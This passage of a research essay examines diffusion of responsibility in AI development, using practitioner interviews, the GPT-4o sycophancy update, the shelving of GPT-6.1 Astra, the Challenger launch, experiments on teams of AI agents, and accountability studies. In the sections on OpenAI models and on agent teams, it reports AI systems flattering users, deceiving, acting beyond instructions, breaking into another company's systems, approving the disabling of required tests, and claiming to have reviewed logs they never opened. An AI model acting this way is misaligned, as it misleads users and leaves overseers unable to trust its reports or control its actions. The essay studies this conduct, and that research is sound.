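Nichol and colleagues noticed that the distancing statements resemble Bandura's moral disengagement, but they do not claim that the psychological process occurred. Some of the statements may be true. For example, a developer who says that a doctor checks every result may be describing the system accurately.

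Few of the developers who recognised a moral problem described doing anything about it, so accepting responsibility was evidently not enough to make them act. Some did not know how to prevent the harm or doubted that they could.

The same person can also give different answers about responsibility at different moments. In *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a developer first said that responsibility for bias did not necessarily lie with any specific group, then suggested that only developers who know the data could remove the bias. An engineer in Widder and Nafus's study worked on a general-purpose framework that he could describe neutrally at work. When friends asked whether he was helping to kill people with drones, he felt he could not deny it.

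Some practitioners did hold back. One engineer in the same study watched a client's videos of garment workers whose workday ran from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m. The client called the project "object tracking", but she feared that the software would be used to report workers for taking breaks. Her team kept giving the project low priority until the client withdrew. Another team removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn a face detector into a system for identifying people.

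Open refusal can also work. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on drone technology for the Pentagon, and the project ended. Orr and Davis treat this as an unusual case, but it shows that having many colleagues join in can strengthen resistance, as two defiant fellow teachers did in Milgram's laboratory.

Most of these interviews took place before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and practice has changed since. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies published up to August 2025. It found that since 2023 companies have created more specialist jobs in responsible AI, and that testing for unfair results has become more routine. Having a specialist makes it more likely that somebody will look for harm, but may also give everyone else a reason to leave that work to the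 specialist.

### Why people might not act

An engineer who does nothing about a harm may lack the power to stop it. In 2022, Tricia Griffin, who studies the ethics of AI at Maastricht University, asked 37 of the 40 developers in her study whether they could pause a project or withdraw a component to investigate a possible harm. Seventeen said they could, 13 said they could only take the matter to a manager, and seven said they could not. If they judged their own authority correctly, lack of authority could explain inaction by the 20 who could not act alone, but not by the other 17. Three developers said they would step in even without permission.

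People may also fear for their jobs. According to Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, Griffin sees few options for developers who object. They can resign, do the work badly on purpose, claim a request is technically impossible, or become whistleblowers. Whistleblowing often ends a career, though the risk depends partly on the law. Griffin also thinks that contributing only a small piece gives developers plausible deniability and makes it easier to go along. This is close to the claim that dividing work weakens restraint, but it is an interviewer's judgement, not a measured effect.

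Commercial pressure is another explanation. More than 120 of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed mention that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other development work. Practitioners describe tight deadlines, small teams and managers who resist checks that would delay a launch. One of Widder and Nafus's participants said he had no time in his normal week to think about responsible AI, and that nobody above him had told him to.

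More than 120 of the studies also report that practitioners don't have enough expertise or training. In one, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what the measures meant. Practitioners who know the rules may still not see that they apply. *Developer Perspectives on Potential Harms of Machine Learning Predictive Analytics* cites evidence that ethical breaches can persist because employees don't connect an ethics code with their own work.

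These two explanations are hard to separate. If more than 120 of 161 studies report weak support and more than 120 report missing knowledge, at least 81 must report both. Lack of time keeps a team from learning, and a team that does not know about a harm will not ask for time to prevent it.

Finally, a specialist may reasonably think they should stay within their role. Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020), in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, observe that engineers may see their duty as making a good, safe product, while managers see theirs as producing revenue. The engineers may expect managers or legal staff to consider the wider effects. Leaving a question to someone else can be sensible when that person knows more about it. A student in Widder and Nafus's study, for example, was building cancer-detection software but did not understand how the X-ray machine produced its images.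 Someone who did would have been better placed to judge the limits of the data.

Staying within a role is a good defence only if someone else actually has the task of looking for harm. In the same study, one company asked engineers to complete ethics assessments, although a researcher who talked to customers thought he could add something useful. Other teams gave the assessment forms to contractors. Under these arrangements, everyone could do their assigned job while nobody with the relevant knowledge looked for harm.

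The public may reinforce this narrow view of the role. Griffin gives the example of the Dutch child benefits scandal, a real counterpart to the benefits case, in which an algorithm treated single mothers and people with foreign-sounding names as more likely to commit fraud. People had set the algorithm's parameters, but Griffin says the public discussion never included the developers. *Excuses, excuses* (2025) reviews earlier studies and finds that developers do recognise duties beyond their role, but have no strong professional community to examine their choices.

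### Telling the explanations apart

All these explanations predict that people will fail to stop some harmful systems. They differ in what would make people act:

| Explanation | Change to make in the benefits case | If the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Little power | Let every team member stop the launch | More people stop it |
| Fear for one's job | Let people object anonymously | More people object |
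| Commercial pressure | Remove the deadline and the cost of delay | More people object |
| Missing knowledge | Tell everyone that 65% of flagged claimants are innocent | More people object |
| Staying within a role | Give one person the job of looking for harm to claimants | That person objects, and others may not |
| Weakened restraint | Have people share the decision instead of making it alone, and change nothing else | Fewer people object |

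Even the result in the last row would need careful interpretation. People who share a decision may keep quiet because they expect a colleague to object, as in the volunteer's dilemma. An experimenter could prevent this by telling each person that the others have approved the launch and that no one else can now stop it. But colleagues' approval might also persuade people that the model is safe, so people deciding alone should hear the same opinions from advisers who have no vote.

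Nobody seems to have run such an experiment with AI practitioners. Only two of the 161 studies in Deng and colleagues' review used controlled experiments, while 106 used interviews. One obstacle is the number of participants needed. If, for example, 40% of evaluators would reject the benefits model when deciding alone and 30% would reject it when sharing the decision, an experiment would need about 360 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The interview studies averaged 27 participants.

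Distance from the victim may be easier to study. In a group exercise described in *Machine learning for precision medicine*, developers at first discussed patients mainly in terms of their data. They began to say "I" when the task required them to imagine being the patient. The exercise did not test whether this change in language would lead them to build a different model or refuse to build one.

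### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, encouraged impulsive acts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's checks.

The designers had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model during training for responses that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy. As with the 65% in the benefits case, the result came from combining separate pieces of work, and nobody chose it.

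Before the launch, the standard tests generally looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers, whose job was to talk to the model, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its launch process included no test for sycophancy.

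The company then had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers, and it launched the update. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version. In its account, OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and wrote "we decided" without naming a person or committee.

Separate evaluators helped here by noticing something that the automated tests and users' ratings had missed. But their impressions were only advice, so even a conscientious evaluator with a vague suspicion had no formal way to stop the update. The tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for deception and false statements mainly to track progress.

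The decision is poor evidence of weakened restraint, because missing knowledge and the rules for launching are enough to explain it. No one can tell whether a single person would have done better, either. Someone who had both talked to the model and controlled the launch might have trusted their own unease, or might have been too pleased with the numbers to feel uneasy.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was an expert's impression and the metrics looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy.

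### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch the following month. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its makers intend. According to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026), Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked it to do without checking with them.

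OpenAI had a commercial reason to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that people expected a major improvement, especially in working without human help. But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two related models the week before, so waiting may have cost it less than it would have cost a company with nothing new to sell.

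| | GPT-4o update | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators' findings | Behaviour "felt" slightly off | Deception and acting beyond instructions |
| Reason to release | Good test results and users' approval | Expected to be a major improvement |
| Decision | Launched, then withdrawn within days | Not released |

The decision about Astra shows that a company can separate testing from release and still hold a model back, but it does not show that conscience was the reason. Executives might have stopped the model because they feared a lawsuit or thought customers would not trust it.

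The contrast between the two decisions suggests that evaluators have more influence when they can report a specific fault that the company has agreed to treat as serious. But the faults also differed, and so did the pressure on OpenAI, whose models had recently broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Two well-publicised decisions at one company are also weak evidence of how often executives overrule evaluators' concerns.

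### The Challenger launch

The decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger was divided among many people, and investigators have documented it in far more detail than any AI release. On January 28, 1986, the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket, where rubber seals called O-rings had not sealed properly in the cold.

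The evening before the launch, 34 engineers and managers from NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, discussed the weather by telephone from three sites. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature on the coldest previous launch. NASA managers challenged their evidence. Thiokol then asked for time to confer privately, and four of its managers decided to approve the launch without giving the engineers a vote.

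A presidential commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer, against their engineers' views. On that reading, commercial pressure overcame people's judgement, and perhaps their consciences.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan also first suspected that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to stay on schedule. After years of studying the records and interviewing participants, she concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that they had followed the rules. Engineers had found damage to an O-ring as early as 1981, analysed it and judged it an acceptable risk. When later flights came back safely with more damage, they accepted that too. She called this gradual process the "normalization of deviance".

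In Vaughan's account, dividing the work did harm mainly by hiding information. Each level of the organisation sent a shorter summary to the one above, and the senior officials who gave final approval never learned about the telephone conference. This could happen without anyone feeling less responsible, and most of the people involved believed they were managing a known risk carefully.

The engineers also accepted the standards by which they lost the argument. NASA expected them to support a recommendation with numbers, and their numbers seemed inconclusive. The worst leak of gas past a seal had happened on the coldest flight, but another serious one had happened at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who argued hardest against launching, was convinced that cold made the seals less safe but could not quantify the effect. His warning, like that of the testers who thought GPT-4o felt slightly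 off, counted for little under the procedure.

The engineers had compared temperatures only among flights with damaged seals. Data on the undamaged flights were also available and would have strengthened their case, but nobody included them that night. The commission later did, and found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of damage on all four of the coldest flights would have been about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission chose the cutoff between cold and warm flights after seeing the results.

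Vaughan's explanation does not rule out weakened restraint, because people can follow a procedure partly to spare themselves from asking whether the result is right. During the private discussion, a senior Thiokol manager told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. We cannot tell from the record of what people said whether this was a way to silence the engineering head's conscience or an ordinary reminder that managers must decide when the evidence is uncertain.

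At least one person still showed moral restraint even though the work was divided. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, opposed the launch and refused to sign the company's approval. A vice president in Utah signed it instead.

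## Do teams of AI agents neglect safety in the same way?

Teams of AI agents often pay less attention to safety than a single agent doing the same job, partly because each agent focuses on its own part of the work. The difference varies greatly between models and tasks, and some models show almost none.

Researchers can compare divided with undivided work more easily using AI agents than AI practitioners, because they can give the same model the same job many times, sometimes as one agent and sometimes as a team. The results also matter because agents now do much of the coding and testing in an AI development pipeline. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites a projection that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code will write over 20% of public code changes on GitHub by the end of the year.

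### One agent or nine

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In some runs, a single agent did all the work. In others, a manager split the work into eight parts, one for each coder. The coders shared files but could not message each other. Every agent in a team ran on the same model.

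The agents had 400 patient records to learn from. The researchers then tested the finished program on 100 other patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, but a missed case of sepsis was fatal. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

No program could meet both goals. Catching 95% of the cases means treating at least 27 patients, so even a program that made no false alarms would cost an average of

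(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

Staying within $1,000 allows only 14 treatments, which would leave at least half of the sepsis cases untreated. The agents therefore had to choose how much safety to give up to save money, rather like the deployer who sets the benefits model's threshold.

| Claude model | Share of sepsis cases caught, team compared with single agent | Extra cases missed, out of 28 |
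|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 points lower | About 17 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower | About 10 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower | About 10 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 points lower | About 1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point lower | Fewer than 1 |

Srinivasan and colleagues ran each arrangement about 30 times per model and assigned runs at random, so using a team caused the large differences. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the widest gap.

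### Where the teams fell short

Another AI model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent in a run had tested the complete program on real patient data, discovered that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than single agents to do each of these things. Some agents that saw the harm said somebody else should fix it, some argued it didn't need fixing, and some carried on without comment.

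Srinivasan and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap these behaviours explain. They measured the single agent's advantage across all five models, then measured it again while holding each behaviour constant in turn. If teams do worse because they test and fix less, the advantage should shrink.

| Held constant | Single agent's advantage |
|---|---|
| Model only | 24.1 points |
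| Also whether any agent tested the program | 18.4 points |
| Also whether any agent discovered harm | 16.8 points |
| Also whether any agent tried to fix it | 3.9 points |

The three behaviours together account for 20.2 of the advantage's 24.1 points, or 84%, and the remaining 3.9 points could easily be chance. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that diffusion of responsibility explains much of the gap.

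The analysis is better evidence of where teams fell short than of why. As the researchers acknowledge, the 84% does not establish causation, because they assigned agents to teams at random but did not assign them to test or fix anything. Trying to fix the program is also closely tied to the result, since a repaired program will usually catch more sepsis, whatever led the agent to repair it. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's final score, which may have influenced its judgements, although it had to support them with quotations.

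The same explanation works less well on a second task. Agents built a program to recommend 50 news articles from a set of 90, half of which were misinformation that tended to attract more readers. With four of the models, teams scored 12 to 17 points lower than single agents on avoiding misinformation, but with Mythos Preview they scored only 3 points lower. Testing, discovering and fixing harm accounted for 16% of the single agent's advantage, a share that was not statistically significant. Teams discovered harm in about 7% of runs on this task, compared with 27% on the sepsis task.

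### What gets lost when a manager splits a task

An earlier study, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), used versions of the same two programming tasks and ten requests for business advice. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams met the business goals better than single agents but scored lower on ethics. The two studies share data and several researchers, so they are not independent evidence.

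In one run of the news task, a single agent built a system that ranked likely misinformation lower, and such articles made up 20% of its top 50. In a team, one agent wrote documentation that also gave reducing misinformation as a goal, but another wrote ranking code that put the articles most likely to be misinformation first. Those articles made up 88% of the team's top 50. Neither agent had seen the other's work. Poor coordination is enough to explain this result, without any loss of restraint.

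The business requests give better evidence about restraint, because an agent could refuse them. In one, a bank wanted to earn more from customers who often refinanced their loans or paid late fees, many of them from poorer households and minority communities. A single agent refused to help target these customers and proposed fairer products. A team of agents recommended focusing on areas with household incomes below $45,000 and keeping records that would help the bank defend the policy to regulators.

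Agents with broad roles in these teams sometimes raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, did not. Their teammates often ignored the objectors' emails and then stopped writing to them. A refusal that would have stopped an agent working alone therefore did not stop the team.

On a seven-point ethics scale, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. Refusals received top marks, but the gap was still 2.27 points when Shen and colleagues excluded them. AI models did the scoring, so the researchers also had people rate 74 proposals without being told which ones teams had written. On a scale from 0 to 1, single agents' proposals averaged 0.72 and teams' averaged 0.38.

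Srinivasan and colleagues found a clear gap between teams and single agents on similar requests with Opus 4.1, some gaps with Opus 4.7, and smaller ones with the other three models. Their comparison excluded runs that produced no proposal, including 124 of 150 single-agent runs in one condition. If many of those agents had refused, the comparison left out some of the clearest examples of moral restraint.

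Newer models do not reliably close the gap. Replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5 almost closed the gap Shen and colleagues found on the business requests and the sepsis task, but left it unchanged on the news task. The later Opus 4.6 and 4.7 showed large gaps on sepsis in the other study, where the teams had a somewhat different structure.

### Which remedies worked?

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several changes to the nine-agent teams. The table gives the average improvement in safety score over an ordinary team, across the five models:

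| Change | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 points | 5.3 points |
| One coder in charge of safety | 26.4 points | 1.5 points |
| Safety lead and written specification | 31.8 points | 8.5 points |
| A single agent instead of a team | 24.1 points | 12.4 points |

The most reliable remedy combined a specification that the manager wrote before dividing the work with a safety lead who could change any file to make the whole system safe. With both, teams matched the single agent on the sepsis task and recovered about two thirds of the difference on the news task, where Opus 4.6 teams still scored about 8 points below the single agent. On the business requests, an independent ethics lead was enough to raise Opus 4.1 teams above the single agent.

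Peer review did not reliably help, whether the reviewers were separate agents, fellow coders or the manager. Telling reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system did not make it reliable. Shen and colleagues describe an agent that approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation, although the code it wrote itself was more balanced. Reviewers there tended to run the existing tests and approve the work.

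In another version, every coder was told that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem, wherever it came from. This did not close the gap on the sepsis task, although putting one coder in charge nearly always helped. The volunteer's dilemma offers a similar reason to name someone in advance. But the manager assigned safety to the lead as a specific task, while the coders who shared responsibility had it as a general duty on top of their own parts, so having a specific job may matter more than being the only one with it.

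Naming a leader does not prevent every failure in a team of agents. Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that each served a different person, such as personal assistants arranging a shared meal. These agents often placed the order before reading another agent's message about what somebody needed. When the researchers reran failed attempts by teams using Claude Opus 5, 46% succeeded with no change, and 47% succeeded when only a lead agent could place the order. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73%.

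### Diffusion or obedience?

An agent that ignores a fault outside its own part may simply be following instructions. Developers train models to do what they are told, and Srinivasan and colleagues accept that keeping to an assignment can be sensible. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it went beyond what people had asked for.

The coders may also have known less than the single agent, because they received their tasks from the manager. The written specification partly tests this explanation, because it gave every coder the safety goals. It raised the safety score, but apparently by making coders more cautious within their own parts. They were no more likely to test the whole program or discover harm, so ignorance of the goals probably does not explain why they had failed to test it.

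Paliskara and colleagues' results fit the obedience explanation better. In a simulated clinic, agents often offered urgent patients a later appointment or advice instead of seeing them that day. Instructions that included a rule against this raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the 84.3% of a single agent serving everyone. The agents were evidently able to do the job, and did it more reliably when told to.

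A cleaner experiment would give an agent one part of the sepsis program and tell it that ordinary software had produced the rest. If the agent still failed to test the whole program, the narrow assignment would be the cause. If it tested the program as often as a single agent does, the presence of other agents would be the more likely cause.

None of these experiments measured felt responsibility, and asking the agents might not help. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents using Meta's Llama 3.3 play a game involving risk and then divide the credit or blame. Among 764 people who played the same game, those who gave more weight to their partner's earnings were less inclined to claim credit for successes and avoid blame for failures. Among 800 agents, this link disappeared once the researchers controlled for how much the partners' choices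 differed. An agent's statement about its responsibility may therefore reveal little about how it will act.

### Models from other companies

Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models. Shen and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, and found no general ethics gap between teams and single agents. GPT-4.1's single agents already scored badly, so the lack of a gap is not reassuring for that model.

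Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested 19 models from many companies. In one task, a teammate asked the model to approve switching off a required software test:

| Model | Approved with one teammate asking | Approved with sixteen in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22% | 43% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 11% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% |
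| Google's Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 0% |

When the other fifteen teammates were neutral, Opus 5.5 approved only 8% of the time, so the size of the team was not the problem. The model gave way to teammates who agreed with each other, which is closer to conformity than to diffusion of responsibility. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 also showed the effect. In a simulated medical emergency, it approved a forbidden procedure in 19% of runs when one teammate asked and 42% when fifteen others supported the request.

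Larger teams also create more work for whoever checks them. In 74% of runs where the Claude models Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 had to review sixteen teammates' test logs, they opened only some of the logs, missed a deletion and still made claims about every log. This never happened with four teammates. The two OpenAI models opened all sixteen logs every time. Only one agent had the job of checking, so the Claude models were not leaving it to another reviewer.

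Wu and colleagues also gave models chances to help with something that was nobody's job. Models failed to help in 872 runs, and they showed signs of noticing the need in only 12% of those. In a closer study of six models, the models acted on a need in 73 of the 76 runs where they noticed it. Unlike the witnesses in bystander experiments, the models mostly seemed unaware of the need, although a model may notice more than it writes down.

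Models sometimes leave a known fault in place when another agent caused it. Five leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI took over jobs in which a weaker model had cheated or written a false record. They handled 81% of these correctly, compared with 97% when they did the same jobs from the start. In many of the failures on coding tasks, the new model pointed out the cheat but left it in place. Fixing another model's work is harder than starting afresh, so only part of this difference may reflect less willingness to put things right.

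### Can agents tell us about people?

Agents learn from human writing that describes famous psychology experiments, so they may imitate the human results without sharing the causes. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that some classic effects appear in agents only when the instructions name the experiment, and that one sentence describing an agent's personality can remove or reverse an effect. Its tests of the bystander effect are still to come.

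Groups of AI agents and groups of people may change in the same direction for different reasons. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) gave six models dilemmas such as whether to push one person to their death to save five. All six rated such acts more acceptable after a group discussion than alone, as people do. Earlier research traced the change in people to greater concern for consequences. In the models, it seemed to come from giving less weight to moral rules or from greater impartiality. The dilemmas were also imaginary, and being willing to sacrifice one person to save five does not necessarily mean having a weaker conscience.

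The experiments with agents are more useful as a source of ideas to test on people. For example, a company could randomly assign some of its evaluation teams a safety lead with authority over the whole system, and see whether those teams found and fixed more faults than the others.

AI agents have no careers to protect, so fear of losing a job is unlikely to explain why they stay silent about a harm. If they have no feelings about responsibility either, a team can neglect a harm simply because of how a manager divided the work and worded the assignments. The same could happen among people, so a human team's failure to stop a harm does not by itself show that its members felt less responsible.

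## Which forms of accountability change what people do?

Having to answer for a decision usually changes how people make it, but not always for the better. Researchers have changed people's behaviour in experiments by asking one person to keep watch, by making people feel identifiable in a group, and by having them sign a declaration about a specific act. None of these experiments involved people building an AI system.

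Accountability can also improve conduct without strengthening moral restraint. If an evaluator tests more carefully only because a reviewer will ask questions, those the testing is meant to protect benefit only while the reviews continue.

### Answering to whom, and for what?

In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, the best-known review of the psychology, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that people think more carefully and self-critically if they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will be accountable to an audience. It also helps if they don't know what the audience thinks, and if the audience wants accuracy and will ask how they reached the decision, not just how it turned out.

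Without these conditions, accountability can do harm. Philip Tetlock told the journalist Julie Beck in an interview that accountability "virtually always influences how people make decisions, but it's not always good". People who know what their audience wants tend to shift their views towards it. People who commit to a view before learning that they must explain themselves tend to look for arguments to defend it.

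Suppose the evaluator of the benefits model has to present the test results to the agency's director, who has already promised savings. The "3% error" figure is the easiest to present. If the evaluator instead expects questions from an outside reviewer whose opinion is unknown, it makes sense to prepare for awkward ones, such as how many of the flagged claimants are innocent.

Employees usually know what their managers want, so companies may find it hard to make them answer to people whose views they don't know. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting. Accountability could lead them to emphasise either the most accurate information or whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to.

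Judging people on their methods protects a careful evaluator from being penalised for bad luck. But *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* points out blind spots in the research that favours this approach. The Challenger launch suggests one danger of judging people this way. In Diane Vaughan's account, the people involved followed their procedures and still made a disastrous decision.

### Asking one person to keep watch

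In the summer of 1972, Thomas Moriarty's research team staged thefts at Jones Beach in New York. One team member left a portable radio on a beach blanket and walked away, and another stole it. According to ABC News' *Re-Creating the 'Beach Blanket Experiment'* (2009), 95% of people nearby intervened if the owner had asked them to watch the things, compared with one in five if the owner had not spoken to them.

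This is a very large effect. If strangers intervene independently and each has a 20% chance of doing so, it takes 14 of them to raise the chance of help above 95%, which is about the chance with one person who has agreed to keep watch.

In *Crime, Commitment, and the Responsive Bystander*, Moriarty (1975) reports that people who had agreed to watch were more likely to notice the theft and, if they noticed it, more likely to stop it. He found a similar effect on intervention when his team stole a suitcase in New York cafeterias. In *Sex Differences in Bystander Intervention in a Theft*, Austin (1979) found in a pretest for a later series of staged thefts that people intervened only if they had promised beforehand.

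The request singled out one person, got a promise from them and showed them who owned the radio. The results do not show which of these mattered most. Knowing who owned it could matter a good deal, because a stranger who sees someone pick up a radio can easily assume it belongs to that person. When ABC News staged the theft again, one man who did nothing said he had thought of calling the lifeguard, then wondered whether it was "nothing".

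Someone assigned to look for harm to claimants should therefore pay more attention to it, as the safety lead seemed to do in teams of AI agents. It is less clear that people would keep a promise under pressure from a manager, since the people on the beach risked an argument with a thief but not their jobs.

### Making people identifiable

People may also behave differently when they feel others can identify them. In *Be aware to care*, Van Bommel, van Prooijen and colleagues (2012) showed students what seemed to be an online support forum, with five messages from people in distress. One writer was thinking of suicide, and another had just learned that their partner's cancer had returned. The students could reply or move on to the next message.

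The forum appeared to have either nobody else online or about 30 people. In the first experiment, some of the 86 students saw their own name in red and every other name in black. In the second, some of the 111 students had a webcam on their monitor and had to check that its light was on.

| | Average replies when alone | Average replies with others online |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary name | 2.95 | 1.86 |
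| Name in red | 1.67 | 2.90 |
| No webcam | 2.50 | 1.59 |
| Webcam | 1.97 | 2.89 |

Students replied less when others were online, which is the usual bystander effect, but adding either the red name or the webcam reversed it, so that they replied more when others were online. Each experiment had only about 20 to 30 students per condition, but chance is an unlikely explanation because both showed the same reversal.

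However, feeling identifiable did not clearly increase the total amount of help. In the first experiment, students whose names appeared in red wrote about 2.3 replies on average across the two situations, compared with about 2.4 for students whose names appeared normally. The red name made students reply more in company and less when alone. Van Bommel and colleagues suggest that students who felt conspicuous but had nobody to impress focused on themselves rather than on the person in need.

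The webcam could not have made students more visible to others on the forum, so feeling observed was apparently enough to change their behavior. In *Intervene to be seen* (2014), the same researchers staged a theft of money with a security camera present. According to Pacific Standard's *I'm No Hero. But, Wait—There's a Camera!*, the camera made people more likely to intervene when other bystanders were present.

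This supports AI companies putting each evaluator's name on their own part of a report instead of having them sign it as a team. It also fits Dietlind Cymek's finding that pairs of monitors who expected individual feedback checked about as carefully as people working alone. But the forum experiments give no reason to think that a camera or a prominent name would make a lone evaluator do better work. The experiments also counted replies without judging their quality, and someone trying to look conscientious might write more warnings without writing better ones.

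### Signing a declaration

Many release procedures end with a signature. A widely cited 2012 paper claimed that people report more honestly if they sign a declaration at the top of a form rather than the bottom, supposedly because signing first makes them think about ethics before they can cheat. The evidence came from two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 participants, and from mileage reports by 13,488 customers of a car insurer.

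Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, ran six new experiments with 5,794 people and found no benefit from signing first. The team included all five researchers who wrote the original paper. One of the six experiments repeated the original paper's first laboratory experiment with 1,235 people. The difference was close to zero, compared with about one standard deviation in the original.

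The team also noticed a problem with the insurance data. Before anyone had signed the new form, cars in one group had travelled an average of 75,035 miles and cars in the other 59,693. Random assignment of so many customers should have produced nearly equal averages. Other researchers then published evidence that someone had fabricated the data. The journal retracted the paper on September 13, 2021 (Many Co-Authors, 2023).

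These failures concern only where people sign. In *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024) tested whether signing helps, with 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money in a sorting task and reported how much they had made, knowing that 35% of the reported sum would go to the Red Cross as a "tax". The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of 21 honesty oaths or no oath.

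| Declaration | People who under-reported | Tax lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 21.9% |
| A general promise of honest information | 27.5% | 18.1% |
| The same, plus "I am an honest person" | 27.8% | 17.9% |
| The same, plus a wish to earn fellow citizens' trust | 28.8% | 21.2% |
| The same, plus "it is my responsibility to report honestly" | 24.4% | 15.8% |
| The same, plus "misreporting is forbidden" | 21.5% | 12.0% |
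| A promise of honest information when reporting income from the task | 18.5% | 11.6% |

Ten of the 21 oaths significantly improved tax payments. The most effective oath, which only named the act, reduced the lost tax by almost half. Reminding people of their responsibility was less effective. This is some evidence that knowing exactly what counts as a lie matters more than feeling responsible.

The best of 21 results is usually partly due to luck. After correcting for this, Zickfeld and colleagues still found a small benefit of 0.17 standard deviations. Signing the oath just before reporting worked slightly better than signing it before the task. Retyping the oath was no more effective overall than ticking a box.

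A specific declaration may work because it keeps people from being comfortably vague, as they could be when they cheated by setting a machine's dial to "maximize profit."

Other evidence suggests that companies should expect only modest gains from honesty oaths. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports that oaths reduced dishonesty by an average of 0.13 standard deviations, though in one of its studies the oath made people less honest. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, an oath cut lying from 56% to 41%, but there was a 7% chance of a drop at least that large if the oath had no effect (one-sided test). The oath reduced lies that benefited the liar at someone else's expense much more than lies that benefited both people. An oath might therefore do little to stop an evaluator from softening a result as a favour to a colleague.

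### Making senior bankers answer by name

Britain has tried personal accountability on a large scale. After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions, and it concluded that nobody is accountable unless a particular individual is.

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime began in March 2016. Each senior manager in a bank has a written statement of responsibilities and must take reasonable steps to fulfil them. There are 21 prescribed responsibilities, each of which should belong to one person (Oxford Law Blogs, 2023). A manager who never asks what is happening in their department is not taking reasonable steps, so wilful ignorance is a poor defence.

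The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, surveyed firms about the regime's effects. Its *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) reports that 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms thought the regime had changed behaviour in the industry for the better. But the firms were answering their own regulator, and the PRA itself advised caution about the result. Reid's *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* adds that the sample covered less than 10% of the industry's 1,500 firms.

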